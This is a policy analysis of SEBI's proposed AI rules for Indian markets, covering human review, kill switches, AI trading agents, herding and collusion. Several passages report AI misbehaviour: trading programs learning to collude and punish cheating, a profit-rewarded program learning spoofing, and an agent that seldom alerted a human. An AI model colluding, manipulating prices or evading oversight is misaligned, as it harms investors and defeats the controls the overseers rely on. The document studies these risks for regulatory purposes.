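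Firms can also get around an exact limit. Suppose SEBI made firms investigate whenever the population stability index, the drift measure described earlier, rose above 0.1. The hypothetical broker's index was about 0.14 with three score bands. If the broker merged the middle and high bands, the index would fall to about 0.09 with the same clients and scores. SEBI would have to specify the method of calculation as well as the limit, and a method that suits one model may not suit another.

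Under a vague duty, a cautious firm may pay for more testing than SEBI wants, while a careless one may do very little and call it adequate. To punish the careless firm, SEBI would have to persuade a tribunal that the firm's testing fell below a standard SEBI never stated. If the rule instead required firms to test each client-facing model at least once a year and keep the report, a missing report would prove the breach.

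Maloo wants SEBI to define the standard of care for directors and compliance officers, set audit cycles and create a system for reporting harmful events. Business Today reported in November 2026 that Rananjay Singh of Enso Group asked for enforceable model validation, audit trails and bias testing, with lighter requirements for routine back-office automation. The DSCI (2025), an Indian industry body for data protection, recommended a glossary of key terms and a threshold to separate minor incidents from major ones. It also wanted SEBI to have firms reduce bias rather than eliminate it, which is more realistic than the call in SEBI's paper to "remove biases from data sets".

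SEBI could set exact rules for some duties and principles for others. Exact rules work well for duties such as how often to audit, how soon to report an incident and how long to keep records. CERT-In already gives organizations six hours to report an incident and requires them to keep logs for 180 days. Principles suit questions that depend on the model, such as which market conditions to test. For those, SEBI could require each firm to write down and explain its own limits before launch, so that an inspector could at least hold the firm to them.

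### Cost and innovation

Parekh, Karia and Matlani (2025), in *Regulating AI in the Securities Market*, welcomed the lighter tier but thought firms would find it hard to build skilled teams, audit trails and technical capacity. Neither they nor SEBI estimated the cost.

Much of the compliance cost is fixed regardless of client numbers, so small firms would pay more per client. Suppose testing, records and an audit cost a two-person advisory firm ₹4 lakh (₹400,000) a year. With 200 clients, that is ₹2,000 per client. A broker with 10 lakh (1 million) clients could spend ₹5 crore (₹50 million) and pay only ₹50 per client. These figures are invented, but a similar gap is likely.

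The tiers would not help the small adviser, because they depend on how a tool is used, not on the firm's size. The adviser would have to meet every duty for its chatbot, while a stock exchange's surveillance model that monitors millions of trades could fall in the lighter tier. The DSCI proposed proportionate audits and easier record-keeping for smaller firms. CERT-In was stricter about high-risk and critical systems, allowing no exemptions for small firms or start-ups. There is some logic to its position, since clients can lose their savings to bad advice from a small firm just as they can from a large one.

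Sharing the checks on AI tools would reduce costs without weakening the standard. Parekh and colleagues suggest a new category of "AI Providers", modelled on SEBI's February 2025 rules for companies that supply trading algorithms to retail investors. Those companies must register with an exchange and act as agents of a broker, although SEBI does not regulate them directly. If AI vendors did the same, an exchange could run the basic checks on a popular chatbot once, instead of 300 advisers each repeating them. Each adviser would still need to test whether the chatbot suited its own clients.

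They also want to place liability on whoever was at fault, partly to avoid investors suing firms that then sue vendors. Tiwari (2025) reported in *FPI lobby opposes Sebi's proposed norms for regulating AI and ML* that the Asia Securities Industry & Financial Markets Association had already asked for shared responsibility in response to SEBI's 2024 consultation. SEBI did not agree, and made firms solely responsible under Regulation 16C. It could still register vendors without changing that rule.

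Others fear that the rules will slow innovation. Business Today quoted Jitin Thapar, a business adviser, as saying that regulation must not become an obstacle to innovation. According to the industry body CII, Pandey has said that SEBI wants a "smarter rulebook" rather than more rules, one that is proportionate to risk and supports innovation. But in his June 2026 speech, which SEBI published, he said that this support "cannot come at the cost of market integrity or investor protection".

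The worry is most serious for cheap financial advice. India has about one registered adviser for every 137,000 investors. Most of these investors will never pay for a human adviser, and many will rely on tips from friends if the full set of duties makes automated advice too expensive to offer. But a faulty chatbot can give the same bad advice to 100,000 people in a week. In September 2026, Pandey said innovation must scale "without risk scaling at the same pace", according to TaxGuru's *SEBI Chairman Addresses Global Fintech Fest 2026* (2026).

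SEBI could increase a firm's duties as its tool reaches more people. Parekh and colleagues want SEBI to let firms test AI tools in its regulatory sandbox, which would also show SEBI how the tools behave. For example, an adviser could start there by offering a chatbot to 500 clients, with a short set of tests and a limit on how much each client may invest. The adviser would pay for an independent audit only before opening the chatbot to everyone.

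## What could human review and a kill switch prevent?

A reviewer can stop a bad recommendation before a client acts on it, but only if the reviewer has enough time to read it and some reason to doubt it. A kill switch limits how long a fault lasts, but it cannot undo trades already made.

### From "possible" to "shall require"

SEBI reported in the 2025 paper that its working group wanted a "human-in-the-loop" throughout each model's development and use, but none of the five principles required one. A firm could satisfy the closest clause, 5.1(l) on manual and auto feedback, without anyone reading the model's recommendations.

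The "possible" measures SEBI suggested in Annexure B include human review for models whose output nobody can explain. They also include kill switches and "human-in-the-loop or human-around-the-loop mechanisms" for models that fail or get out of control.

By June 2026, Pandey was calling the human-in-the-loop approach an important part of SEBI's roadmap. His August statement that the framework "shall require" both controls also appears in nearly the same words in News Arena India's *SEBI to soon issue AI/ML guidelines for capital markets* (2026), so the wording is unlikely to be one reporter's mistake.

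According to ETV Bharat's *Balancing Tech And Trust* (2026), no company could rely solely on AI for the critical decisions Pandey mentioned in November, though this is the outlet's paraphrase. The number of reviewers a broker needs depends on what SEBI counts as critical. It needs a large staff if every fund recommendation is critical, but may need only one or two people if the term covers just frozen accounts and very large orders.

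### Approving, supervising and checking afterwards

The hypothetical broker could put a person in charge of its fund recommender in several ways. An employee could approve each recommendation before the app shows it, which is what "human in the loop" normally means. The app could instead send recommendations straight to clients while an employee watches the results and can intervene, which is often called "human on the loop". Some clients would then get bad advice before the employee acted. The broker could also have someone read a sample of the previous day's messages each morning. That would be too late to stop those messages, but the broker could still warn the clients and fix the cause.

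SEBI's "human-in-the-loop" seems to mean that a person approves the AI's decisions. "Human-around-the-loop" is a less common term, and probably means that a person supervises from outside the process, perhaps including later checks. SEBI defined neither term and joined them with "or", so a firm could have picked the cheaper one. Pandey has since mentioned only humans in the loop. He may have meant to rule out supervision alone, or he may have used the more familiar phrase loosely.

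Maloo criticized SEBI for this vagueness and argued that manual oversight cannot work in high-frequency trading. He is right if oversight means approving each order, since nobody can read an order that a program sends within a fraction of a second. But a person can still set the program's limits beforehand and shut it down, so exempting fast trading from all human control would be a mistake. Maloo's proposal to match supervision to each use's speed, complexity and importance allows for such controls.

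The final guidelines should also say whose approval counts. Otherwise, a broker could claim that the client is the human in the loop because she decides whether to buy the fund that the app recommends. But she came to the app for advice because she could not judge the funds herself. The South Korean pension savers were also free to change the AI's allocation, and it still influenced their choices. For advice, the reviewer should be someone at the firm who knows the products.

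### Twenty reviewers for one app

If the broker's app makes 600 recommendations an hour and a proper review takes two minutes, the broker would need 20 full-time reviewers, and more to cover breaks. With two reviewers, each recommendation would get 12 seconds. A reviewer could read the message in that time but could hardly compare it with the client's income, savings and plans.

Two reviewers can properly read 60 recommendations an hour, so it matters which 60 they get. If 12 of the 600 are unsuitable, a random sample of 60 would contain about one of them. The broker could instead send the reviewers every share fund recommended to a client who needs the money within three years. They might then see most of the 12, if this is the kind of mistake the model makes. The broker should keep part of the sample random to find unexpected mistakes.

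Some checks don't need a person. A fixed rule could block equity funds for anyone who needs the money within a year, leaving reviewers free for harder cases, such as a client who describes a medical bill in one message and asks for high returns in the next.

### Why reviewers accept bad advice

Enough time does not guarantee a good review, because people tend to accept what a machine suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked on six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken a course in using AI and were free to ignore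 the suggestions.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for a business problem. Management consultants used financial data and interview notes to choose which of a company's brands deserved investment. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4, then a leading model, would probably get it wrong. About 84% of consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those who used it and about 60% of those who also had a short training session on how to use it. Current models would probably do better on the task, but reviewers could also become less watchful as errors become rarer.

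Oversight may not catch unfairness either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. In interviews, they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who sees one loan or one fund at a time is also unlikely to notice a pattern across thousands of clients, so the broker would need group statistics to find it.

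None of these studies tested people whose job is to review investment advice, and a reviewer who answers to SEBI may be more careful. But doctors and consultants are also used to answering for their judgments, so the results are a reason to doubt that a reviewer's signature alone is good evidence that the advice is sound.

One remedy is to make reviewers think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Some had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so reviewers allowed to choose their own software might pick a less effective design.

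The broker could have reviewers write down how much risk a client can bear before they see the recommended fund. If this lengthened a review from two minutes to three, the broker would need 30 reviewers instead of 20. The broker could also slip 20 recommendations it knows are bad into each week's work. If the reviewers stopped only 12, the broker would know its review was missing roughly two in five bad recommendations. SEBI would learn more from that miss rate than from the number of recommendations reviewed.

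### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A kill switch is most useful when a system acts too fast for anyone to review its actions. Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, needed one on 1 August 2012, when its software failed. The software used no AI, but the failure is well documented in an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which fined the firm $12 million.

Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused an on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until the order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed shares and had not retested Power Peg.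 When the market opened, the setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders without checking whether the customer's order was complete.

Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

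Staff at Knight had chances to catch the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them. After the market opened, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that positions were building up. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, so its technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

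Knight therefore had humans on the loop, but it had not decided in advance when they should stop everything. It had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected that limit to any control that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that pace an automatic switch tied to the limit would have stopped the system within about a second.

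Stopping the orders would not have removed the positions Knight already held. A kill switch can also leave a firm exposed when its program is working correctly. For example, a program might buy 10,000 shares at ₹500 each and then sell futures to protect against a fall in the price. If the switch trips between the two trades, the firm holds ₹50 lakh of unprotected shares, and a 3% fall costs it ₹1.5 lakh. Someone has to decide whether to sell the shares or complete the hedge, and needs a way to place that order while the program is off.

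A kill switch that trips too easily also does harm. If the broker's app stopped taking orders during every sharp fall, clients could not sell when they most wanted to. For a program that trades on its own, a limit on losses or positions is a sensible trigger. But an app that gives advice can run smoothly while recommending unsuitable funds, so the broker would need a different trigger, such as a sudden doubling in the share of retired clients told to buy risky funds. Pressing the switch would stop new recommendations, but the broker would still have to contact clients who had already followed the old ones.

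### The switches India already has

India had rules for runaway trading programs before Knight's failure. SEBI's *Broad Guidelines on Algorithmic Trading* (2012), a circular of 30 March that year, covers any order generated by "automated execution logic". It therefore applies to a program whether or not the program uses AI. Several people or systems can stop one:

| Who stops it | Signal | What stops |
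|---|---|---|
| The broker's algorithm system | Pre-set signs of a loop or runaway | The algorithm |
| The exchange | A dysfunctional algorithm | The algorithm, and its outstanding orders |
| The exchange, in an emergency | Left to the exchange | The broker's whole terminal |

Before releasing an order, the broker's system must check its price, quantity and value against the exchange's limits. An algorithm must also account for all its completed, uncompleted and unconfirmed orders before it sends more. Power Peg could no longer do this, so a working check of this kind would probably have prevented most of Knight's trades.

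SEBI specified that exchanges should remove a faulty algorithm's outstanding orders, but not what should happen to shares the algorithm has already bought. The broker presumably has to deal with those.

SEBI's *Trading Software and Technology*, a draft that gathers these and later rules into one document, requires a system audit every six months. It also penalizes brokers that flood an exchange with orders but complete few trades. A broker that the exchange has penalized for this more than ten times in 30 trading days can't trade with its own money for the first hour of the next trading day. SEBI took comments on the draft until 13 July 2026.

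Pandey's kill switch would add to these rules mainly for AI tools that do not place orders, such as the broker's recommender. SEBI has not yet said who must be able to stop those tools, or on what signal.

### Ordinary investors and hidden strategies

SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular of 4 February, extended the framework to individuals who trade through an API. An API lets a program send orders to a broker. An exchange must approve each algorithm that a broker offers and give it an identifier, which goes on every order. SEBI described the kill switch as "the last level of defence" against a malfunction and expected it to trip automatically under pre-defined conditions. Exchanges must be able to use it on a single algorithm's orders, so one faulty strategy need not stop all of a broker's clients from trading.

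Brokers were slow to adapt their systems. The rules were due to start on 1 August 2025, but SEBI (2025) delayed them in stages and applied them to all brokers only from 1 April 2026.

The circular distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic users can see and replicate, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic they can't. Anyone who provides a black box algorithm must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on each one. If the logic changes, the provider must write a new report and register the algorithm again.

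This makes a named, regulated person answer for a hidden strategy, but it does not reveal the strategy to the investor. It also works poorly for models that keep learning. According to Angel One, an Indian broker, registration takes 7 working days for execution algorithms with disclosed logic and 10 for others. If retraining a model counts as changing its logic, a provider that retrained every night would have a new version waiting before the exchange had approved the last. Otherwise, the model could drift far from the one in the research report without a new registration. SEBI could settle this by requiring a new registration when a model's behaviour on a fixed set of tests changes by more than a stated amount.

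Investors who write their own programs can send up to 10 orders per second without registering a strategy, according to *A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular on the new retail algo trading* by Zerodha, one of India's largest brokers. That allows 225,000 orders over a trading day of six and a quarter hours. The limit keeps individuals from straining the exchange's systems, but a program could lose all of its owner's savings with far fewer orders.

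NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) adds some protection. NSE treats every order that a client sends through an API as algorithmic and bans market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. A faulty program therefore has to set a price, which limits how much it can overpay on any one order. NSE also requires providers' strategies to run on the broker's servers so that the broker keeps control of the risk.

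Self-written programs are the exception and run on the client's own computer. Orders from those below the threshold carry a standard tag instead of an identifier for each strategy. Many unrelated programs share this tag, so the exchange's switch for a single algorithm is of little use. The broker can do better by blocking the client's API key, the code that identifies that client's connection.

### When an AI agent places the orders

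Some investors can now have a language model place their orders. *Zerodha Trade GPT*, an entry in the MCP Market software directory, describes a third-party tool that lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT buy and sell shares through Zerodha when the user types a request in plain language. The entry does not show how many people use the tool.

Zerodha has its own service for connecting accounts to AI assistants. In *Introducing Kite MCP*, a discussion of it on Zerodha's forum, one user complained that logging in through Claude ended their session on Zerodha's trading website. Anyone with that problem could not watch the account on the website while the assistant was connected.

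The 2025 circular was written for programs with a fixed strategy. It lets investors use algorithms they developed themselves "using programming knowledge". It is unclear whether that includes a person who tells an assistant to "look after my shares". The AI company might count as an algorithm provider, but it supplied a general assistant and may know nothing about the trades. If the company did count, its model would almost certainly be a black box.

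An agent can also do serious harm without triggering any of the existing switches. A client might have ₹8 lakh spread evenly over ten stocks. Her agent reads a false report that the market is about to close for a month, and over five minutes it sells everything in ten orders of ₹80,000. Each order has a normal price and size, and the agent isn't stuck in a loop. The exchange would see an investor legally selling her shares.

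A limit set by the broker would help more. If the agent could sell no more than ₹80,000 a day without the client's approval, the first order would go through and the second would wait for her. The approval request should come from the broker's app and show the actual order, because the agent's summary might be wrong. Requests should also be rare, because a client who gets 30 a day will probably start approving them without reading, much as the reviewer with 12 seconds would.

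The broker should not rely on the agent to ask for help. In Khatchadourian's tests, described earlier, an agent handling the same faulty record three times alerted a human only once. The limit therefore has to be built into the broker's system, where the agent cannot skip it.

Closing the chat window isn't enough to shut down an agent, because orders it has already placed may still be waiting at the exchange. The broker would have to block the API key and cancel those orders. If the client had connected the same agent to an account at another broker, the agent could keep trading there. Angel One notes that every API session must close before the next trading day, so a forgotten agent should lose access overnight unless its owner has given it the means to log back in.

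## Could the proposals contain risks that spread across the market?

The proposals would only partly contain risks that spread across the market. SEBI's five principles deal with one firm at a time, but a market can be fragile even when every firm in it has tested its models well. SEBI covers market-wide risks mainly in Annexure B, a list of optional controls, most of which a single firm could not carry out.

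Suppose three brokers each use a model that misreads the same market signal 10% of the time. If the models err independently, all three are wrong together once in 1,000 readings (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the brokers share one model, all three are wrong together once in 10. Each broker's tests would show 90% accuracy in both cases, so its auditor would not notice the difference.

Using different models may not help much if they depend on the same data. Suppose each of the three models is still wrong 10% of the time, but a faulty data feed causes all of them to be wrong together 5% of the time, and their other mistakes are independent. All three would then be wrong at the same time about once in 20 times.

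Markets cope much better with independent mistakes than with shared ones. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 study by the economists Gode and Sunder, whose simulated traders made random bids but could not trade at a loss. Their market was almost as efficient as one with human traders, but the simulated traders' mistakes were independent. AI agents running the same model may all make the same mistake at once, so a market that can handle random traders may not be able to handle these agents.

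SEBI's annex suggests these controls for market-wide risks:

| Risk | Possible control | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Herding and collusion | Varied models and data | Firms, with SEBI's encouragement |
| Herding and collusion | Watching for similar AI-driven strategies | Stock exchanges |
| Herding and collusion | Regular audits for collusive patterns | SEBI did not say |
| Herding and collusion | Trading halts | Stock exchanges |
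| Dependence on a few AI providers | Reporting vendors' names | Firms |
| Dependence on a few AI providers | Designating critical vendors | Presumably SEBI |
| Fabricated content | Digital signatures in AI-generated content | Mainly AI companies |
| Fabricated content | Reporting suspicious activity | Firms |
| Fabricated content | Public awareness campaigns | SEBI did not say |

Pandey has since acknowledged that supervising firms separately is not enough. In May 2026 he said that one weak link could endanger the wider market, according to IANS's *SEBI mulls advisory on risks from next gen AI tools* (2026).

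### When many traders follow the same model

Herding occurs when many traders buy or sell the same thing at once because they copy one another or rely on the same tools. AI advice could cause it even if people place all the orders. In the South Korean pension experiment described earlier, the gap between two groups' portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the AI's recommendations. Suppose a million Indian clients, each with ₹1 lakh in shares, get advice from a popular model to sell a tenth of their holdings. If they responded as strongly as the Korean savers, they would sell about ₹370 crore (₹3.7 billion) of shares. If the model recommends selling when prices fall, its next round of advice could push prices down further.

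The evidence that AI causes herding in real markets is weak. Malik (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Governance*, summarizes a 2024 International Monetary Fund report on exchange-traded funds, whose units investors trade like shares. AI-driven funds traded much more than ordinary active funds, and their trading rose sharply in the turmoil of March 2020. But this doesn't show that the funds herded, since some may have been buying what others were selling.

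The Flash Crash of May 2010, a sudden fall and recovery in US share prices, is evidence that automated traders can make a fall worse. According to research that Aldridge cites, high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but amplified it as willing buyers and sellers disappeared. Their programs were older than today's AI models, so we can learn little from the crash about how often the newer models would behave alike.

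AI might also reduce herding. Many small investors already act on the same tips, but an app that based its advice on each client's needs might suggest buying shares to a 30-year-old on the same day that it suggested selling to a retired client. That benefit would disappear if the app gave everyone the same view of the market.

SEBI's suggestion that firms use varied models conflicts with each firm's interest in using the best one. Suppose the three brokers replace their independent models with a shared one that is wrong 8% of the time. Each broker's clients usually get better advice, but all three brokers are wrong together about 1 time in 12 instead of 1 in 1,000. SEBI would find it hard to order one of them to keep a worse model for the sake of the market. It would be easier to limit how much money can follow one model's advice without a second check.

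Exchanges can see orders but not the reasoning behind them. If 100 trading programs decided independently, with even odds of buying or selling, at least 70 would sell at the same moment only about four times in 100,000. An exchange that saw this happen often would know the programs were not independent, but they might all be reacting sensibly to real news, such as a bank failure.

To separate the two explanations, the exchange could compare programs that use the same model with programs that use other models. If 85 of 100 users of one model sold after an announcement, compared with 55 of 100 other traders, the shared model would be a likely cause. The exchange would need to know which model each program used. The identifiers on retail algorithmic orders show which strategy placed an order, but SEBI has not required them to show which AI model the strategy uses.

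### What a trading halt can do

Trading halts are the most developed of these controls, because India has had market-wide halts since 2001. They stop trading in shares and share derivatives across the country when either of the two main indices, the Sensex or the Nifty 50, rises or falls far enough.

| Index move | Before 1 pm | 1 pm to 2 pm | 2 pm to 2:30 pm | From 2:30 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
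| 10% | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | No halt |
| 15% | 1 hour 45 minutes | 45 minutes | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |
| 20% | Rest of the day | Rest of the day | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

A halt gives people time to check whether there is a good reason for a price move. On 13 March 2020, trading stopped after a 10% fall, and the market finished the day higher than it had started. Ten days later trading stopped again, but prices fell further after it resumed, and the Sensex lost about 13% that day. Neither case shows what the halt achieved, because nobody knows what prices would have done without it.

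Trading halts would be less useful against a faulty shared model. If the model has misread a central bank statement, it may make the same error after a 45-minute halt and resume selling. Firms would have to use the halt to find the error or switch off the model.

The index thresholds are also too high to be triggered by a fall in one company's shares. If a company makes up 5% of an index and its shares fall by 20%, that alone lowers the index by only 1%. Individual shares have their own daily price limits, but for those with futures and options the limit starts at 10% and the exchange can widen it during the day.

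### Can trading programs learn to collude?

Herding usually moves prices too far, but colluding traders may hold back and keep prices from moving far enough. Suppose two funds learn that a share priced at ₹100 is worth ₹112. Every 100 shares they buy raise the price by ₹1, and both funds pay the final price.

| | Fund A buys | Fund B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
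| Both compete | 400 | 400 | ₹108 | ₹1,600 | ₹1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | ₹106 | ₹1,800 | ₹1,800 |
| Only B holds back | 450 | 300 | ₹107.50 | ₹2,025 | ₹1,350 |

If both funds hold back, each earns ₹200 more and the people selling to them get ₹2 less per share. The price also ends up further from the share's real value. But each fund can earn even more if it stops holding back while the other continues, so the arrangement will last only if something discourages them from doing so.

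In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs could learn to collude without instructions or communication. They simulated a market in which two programs received information about an asset's value. Other participants traded at random or responded only to the price, and a market maker set prices. The programs used Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error method in which a program scores each possible trade and updates the score after seeing the result. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

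When there was little random trading, the programs learned to limit their trading and punish cheating. After a large unexpected price move, both traded aggressively for about two periods, then limited their trading again. They did not respond to small moves. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn. When the researchers hid the previous period's price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared because the programs could no longer detect cheating.

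When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could not detect cheating but still earned extra profits because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program scores a bold trade at 10 and a cautious one at 9, and gives each new result a weight of 1%, as in the study's main set-up. Ignoring future profits, an unlucky result of −200 cuts the bold trade's score to 7.9 (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200). The program then switches to the cautious trade and rarely tries the bold one again, so the bold trade's score stays too low. A lucky result of +200 would raise the score to 11.9, but the program would then keep making the bold trade, and further results would gradually correct the score. Over time, both programs trade too cautiously, which raises their joint profits.

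These results show that collusion is possible, but not that it is common. The main experiments had only two informed traders, and collusion weakened as their number rose. Collusion is therefore more plausible in thinly traded Indian shares, where few professional firms compete, than in the shares of the largest companies. The programs were also much simpler than language models, which might behave differently.

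The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one period a second, even 20 million would take more than three years of trading in India, and firms would probably replace their programs before then. At 1,000 periods a second, the same 20 million would take less than a day.

Newer methods may learn to collude faster. Frick (2026) found in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that two programs setting product prices could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, the programs had learned to punish a one-period price cut enough to make it unprofitable. The simulated product market had steady demand and costs, so collusion was probably easier to learn there than in a share market.

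Market makers, who earn the gap between their buying and selling prices, might collude too. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites a simulation by Cont and Xiong in which rival programs settled on wider gaps than competition would produce. Investors would pay slightly more for every trade, though no single trade would look suspicious.

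Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the word implies a secret agreement and the programs made none. This is a reasonable point about blame, and it matters for enforcement because competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent. But the sellers in the example lose ₹2 a share even without an agreement.

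The annex's audits for "collusive patterns" would therefore have to examine how programs behave as well as messages between firms' staff. An auditor could feed a program a sudden price jump in a test market and see whether it responds with a short burst of aggressive trading. This might catch the punishment strategy, but not excessive caution, because a program with that flaw does not react to cheating. The auditor would also need to test competing firms' programs together, and SEBI or an exchange would have to arrange that because rivals are unlikely to share their programs.

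Varied models would not rule out collusion either. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says that similar algorithms make collusion easier but that it can occur without them. Trading halts would probably not help, because programs that collude by holding back do not cause the large price moves that trigger halts.

A learning program might also start manipulating prices without being told to. According to Malik, the Dutch markets regulator warned in an April 2026 report that a program rewarded for profit could learn spoofing, which means placing orders that are meant to be cancelled, to move the price. A firm could reduce this risk by penalizing excessive cancellations during training, and exchanges can check order records for such cancellations.

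### Dependence on a few AI providers

If many brokers rent the same AI model, a failure at its provider could disable all their tools at once. The damage would depend on what the tools do. Clients can wait an hour for a chatbot to explain a fund's charges, but a broker that uses the model to manage risk may need an answer within seconds.

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) examined how well authorities track such risks. It drew on interviews, public data and an early 2025 survey with 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Most respondents collected data on AI adoption, but few collected any on whether AI was making markets move together. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none more often.

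The survey measures how closely authorities are monitoring the risks, not how large the risks are. Financial firms appeared to make little use of generative AI for critical functions in 2025, which is somewhat reassuring about the effects of an outage. But adoption may have changed a great deal since then, and annual surveys would be slow to show it.

SEBI's suggestion that firms report their AI vendors' names would cost little and build on the inventory SEBI started in 2019. But a list of vendors could hide how many brokers depend on the same model. Suppose 20 vendors each supply 5% of India's brokers, but 15 of the vendors run their products on the same language model and the other five each use a different one. On the Herfindahl index, which measures concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares and has a maximum of 10,000, the vendors score only 500, but the models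 score 5,750 (75² + 5 × 5²). SEBI would therefore need to ask which model each product uses and who runs the computers behind it.

The answers would also need common definitions. The Financial Stability Board found that when firms modify a third-party model, some report it as third-party and others as their own. If SEBI did not settle this, a broker that made small changes to a popular model could be left out of the count of firms using it.

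A contract for a second AI model does little to protect a broker if both models run in the same data centre, or if the broker has never tested the second one with its own prompts and data. Small firms may not be able to afford a second contract, so a fallback that does not need AI would be more realistic for them.

### Could SEBI supervise a foreign AI company?

SEBI's power over a foreign AI company is doubtful. Regulation 16C covers the firms that use a model but not the company that makes it. Section 11B of the 1992 act lets SEBI give directions to people "associated with the securities market" as well as to registered firms. A company that sells a general-purpose model from California could argue that it has no such association. Even if SEBI won that argument, it might struggle to enforce an order abroad.

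The annex offers a way around this problem. If SEBI designated an AI company as a critical provider, Indian firms using its models might have to report performance results and audit findings more often. SEBI can impose that duty without the AI company's consent. The extra paperwork for using the dominant provider would also give firms a reason to consider smaller ones.

But firms can report only what they know. A broker can measure how often a rented model fails to respond, but it can't tell whether the AI company has a spare data centre or could survive a cyberattack. The annex says that SEBI could monitor critical vendors' resilience, but doesn't explain how SEBI would get the information. SEBI could require firms to include a right to this information in their contracts, and large brokers acting together would be more likely to get it than one small adviser. As a last resort, SEBI could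 bar firms from using a provider that refused, but if most of the market relied on that provider, the ban could itself cause disruption.

The domestic AI model that a SEBI committee is studying would be easier to supervise. But if hundreds of small firms used it for compliance, they might all miss the same kinds of breach.

### Fabricated news and accounts

Generative AI makes it cheap to produce a false news report, convincing but false company accounts or a fake video of a chief executive resigning. Suppose a manipulator bets against a company by selling 1 lakh (100,000) borrowed shares at ₹200. False company accounts then spread online, the price falls by 6%, and the manipulator buys the shares back at ₹188, making ₹12 lakh before costs. The price may recover within 20 minutes, but an investor whose automatic order sold her shares at ₹190 has already taken a loss.

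False reports have moved prices before. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on social media, and US share prices dipped for a few minutes before officials denied the story. The dip was small and brief, perhaps because people nearby could see that there had been no explosion. False financial statements for a small company would take longer to disprove.

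Trading programs that read the news could make the problem worse. According to Malik, the International Monetary Fund found that prices have reacted faster to US central bank announcements since language models became available. Faster reactions are useful when the news is true, but they leave people less time to correct false news before programs trade on it. A manipulator who learns how to fool one widely used model can also affect all its users.

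SEBI's main technical suggestion is to put digital signatures in AI-generated content so that people can recognize it. This works only if the AI company adds the signature and the manipulator leaves it there. A manipulator could use a model that adds no signature, and investors might then trust the false accounts more because they don't appear to be AI-generated.

Digitally signing genuine documents would be more useful. Listed companies could sign their results before filing them with an exchange, and firms could set their trading programs to ignore results without a valid signature. This would not cover rumours or leaked videos, and signatures can also fail. An October 2026 advisory listed on SEBI's *Cyber Suraksha* portal warns of compromised certificates from eMudhra, an Indian company that issues certificates used to verify digital signatures.

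Reports of suspicious activity could help SEBI find the person behind a false story, especially if brokers combined them with records of who had bet that the price would fall. SEBI's 2003 regulations on unfair trading already forbid anyone from knowingly planting false news to induce trades, whatever tool they use, so a new ban on AI-generated lies would add little. The difficulty is identifying the culprit quickly enough to freeze the profits.

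### SEBI's response to AI-driven cyber threats

SEBI has moved much faster on cyberattacks, a market-wide risk that has no row of its own in Annexure B. It was responding to Claude Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic that can find unknown weaknesses in software. This ability can help firms repair their systems or help criminals break into them.

On 23 April 2026, India's Finance Ministry met the central bank, the heads of commercial banks and government technology officials, and called for immediate precautions, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *SEBI Advisory on AI-Driven Vulnerabilities* (2026). Twelve days later, SEBI issued a circular, *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026), to exchanges, brokers, mutual funds, advisers and most other firms it supervises.

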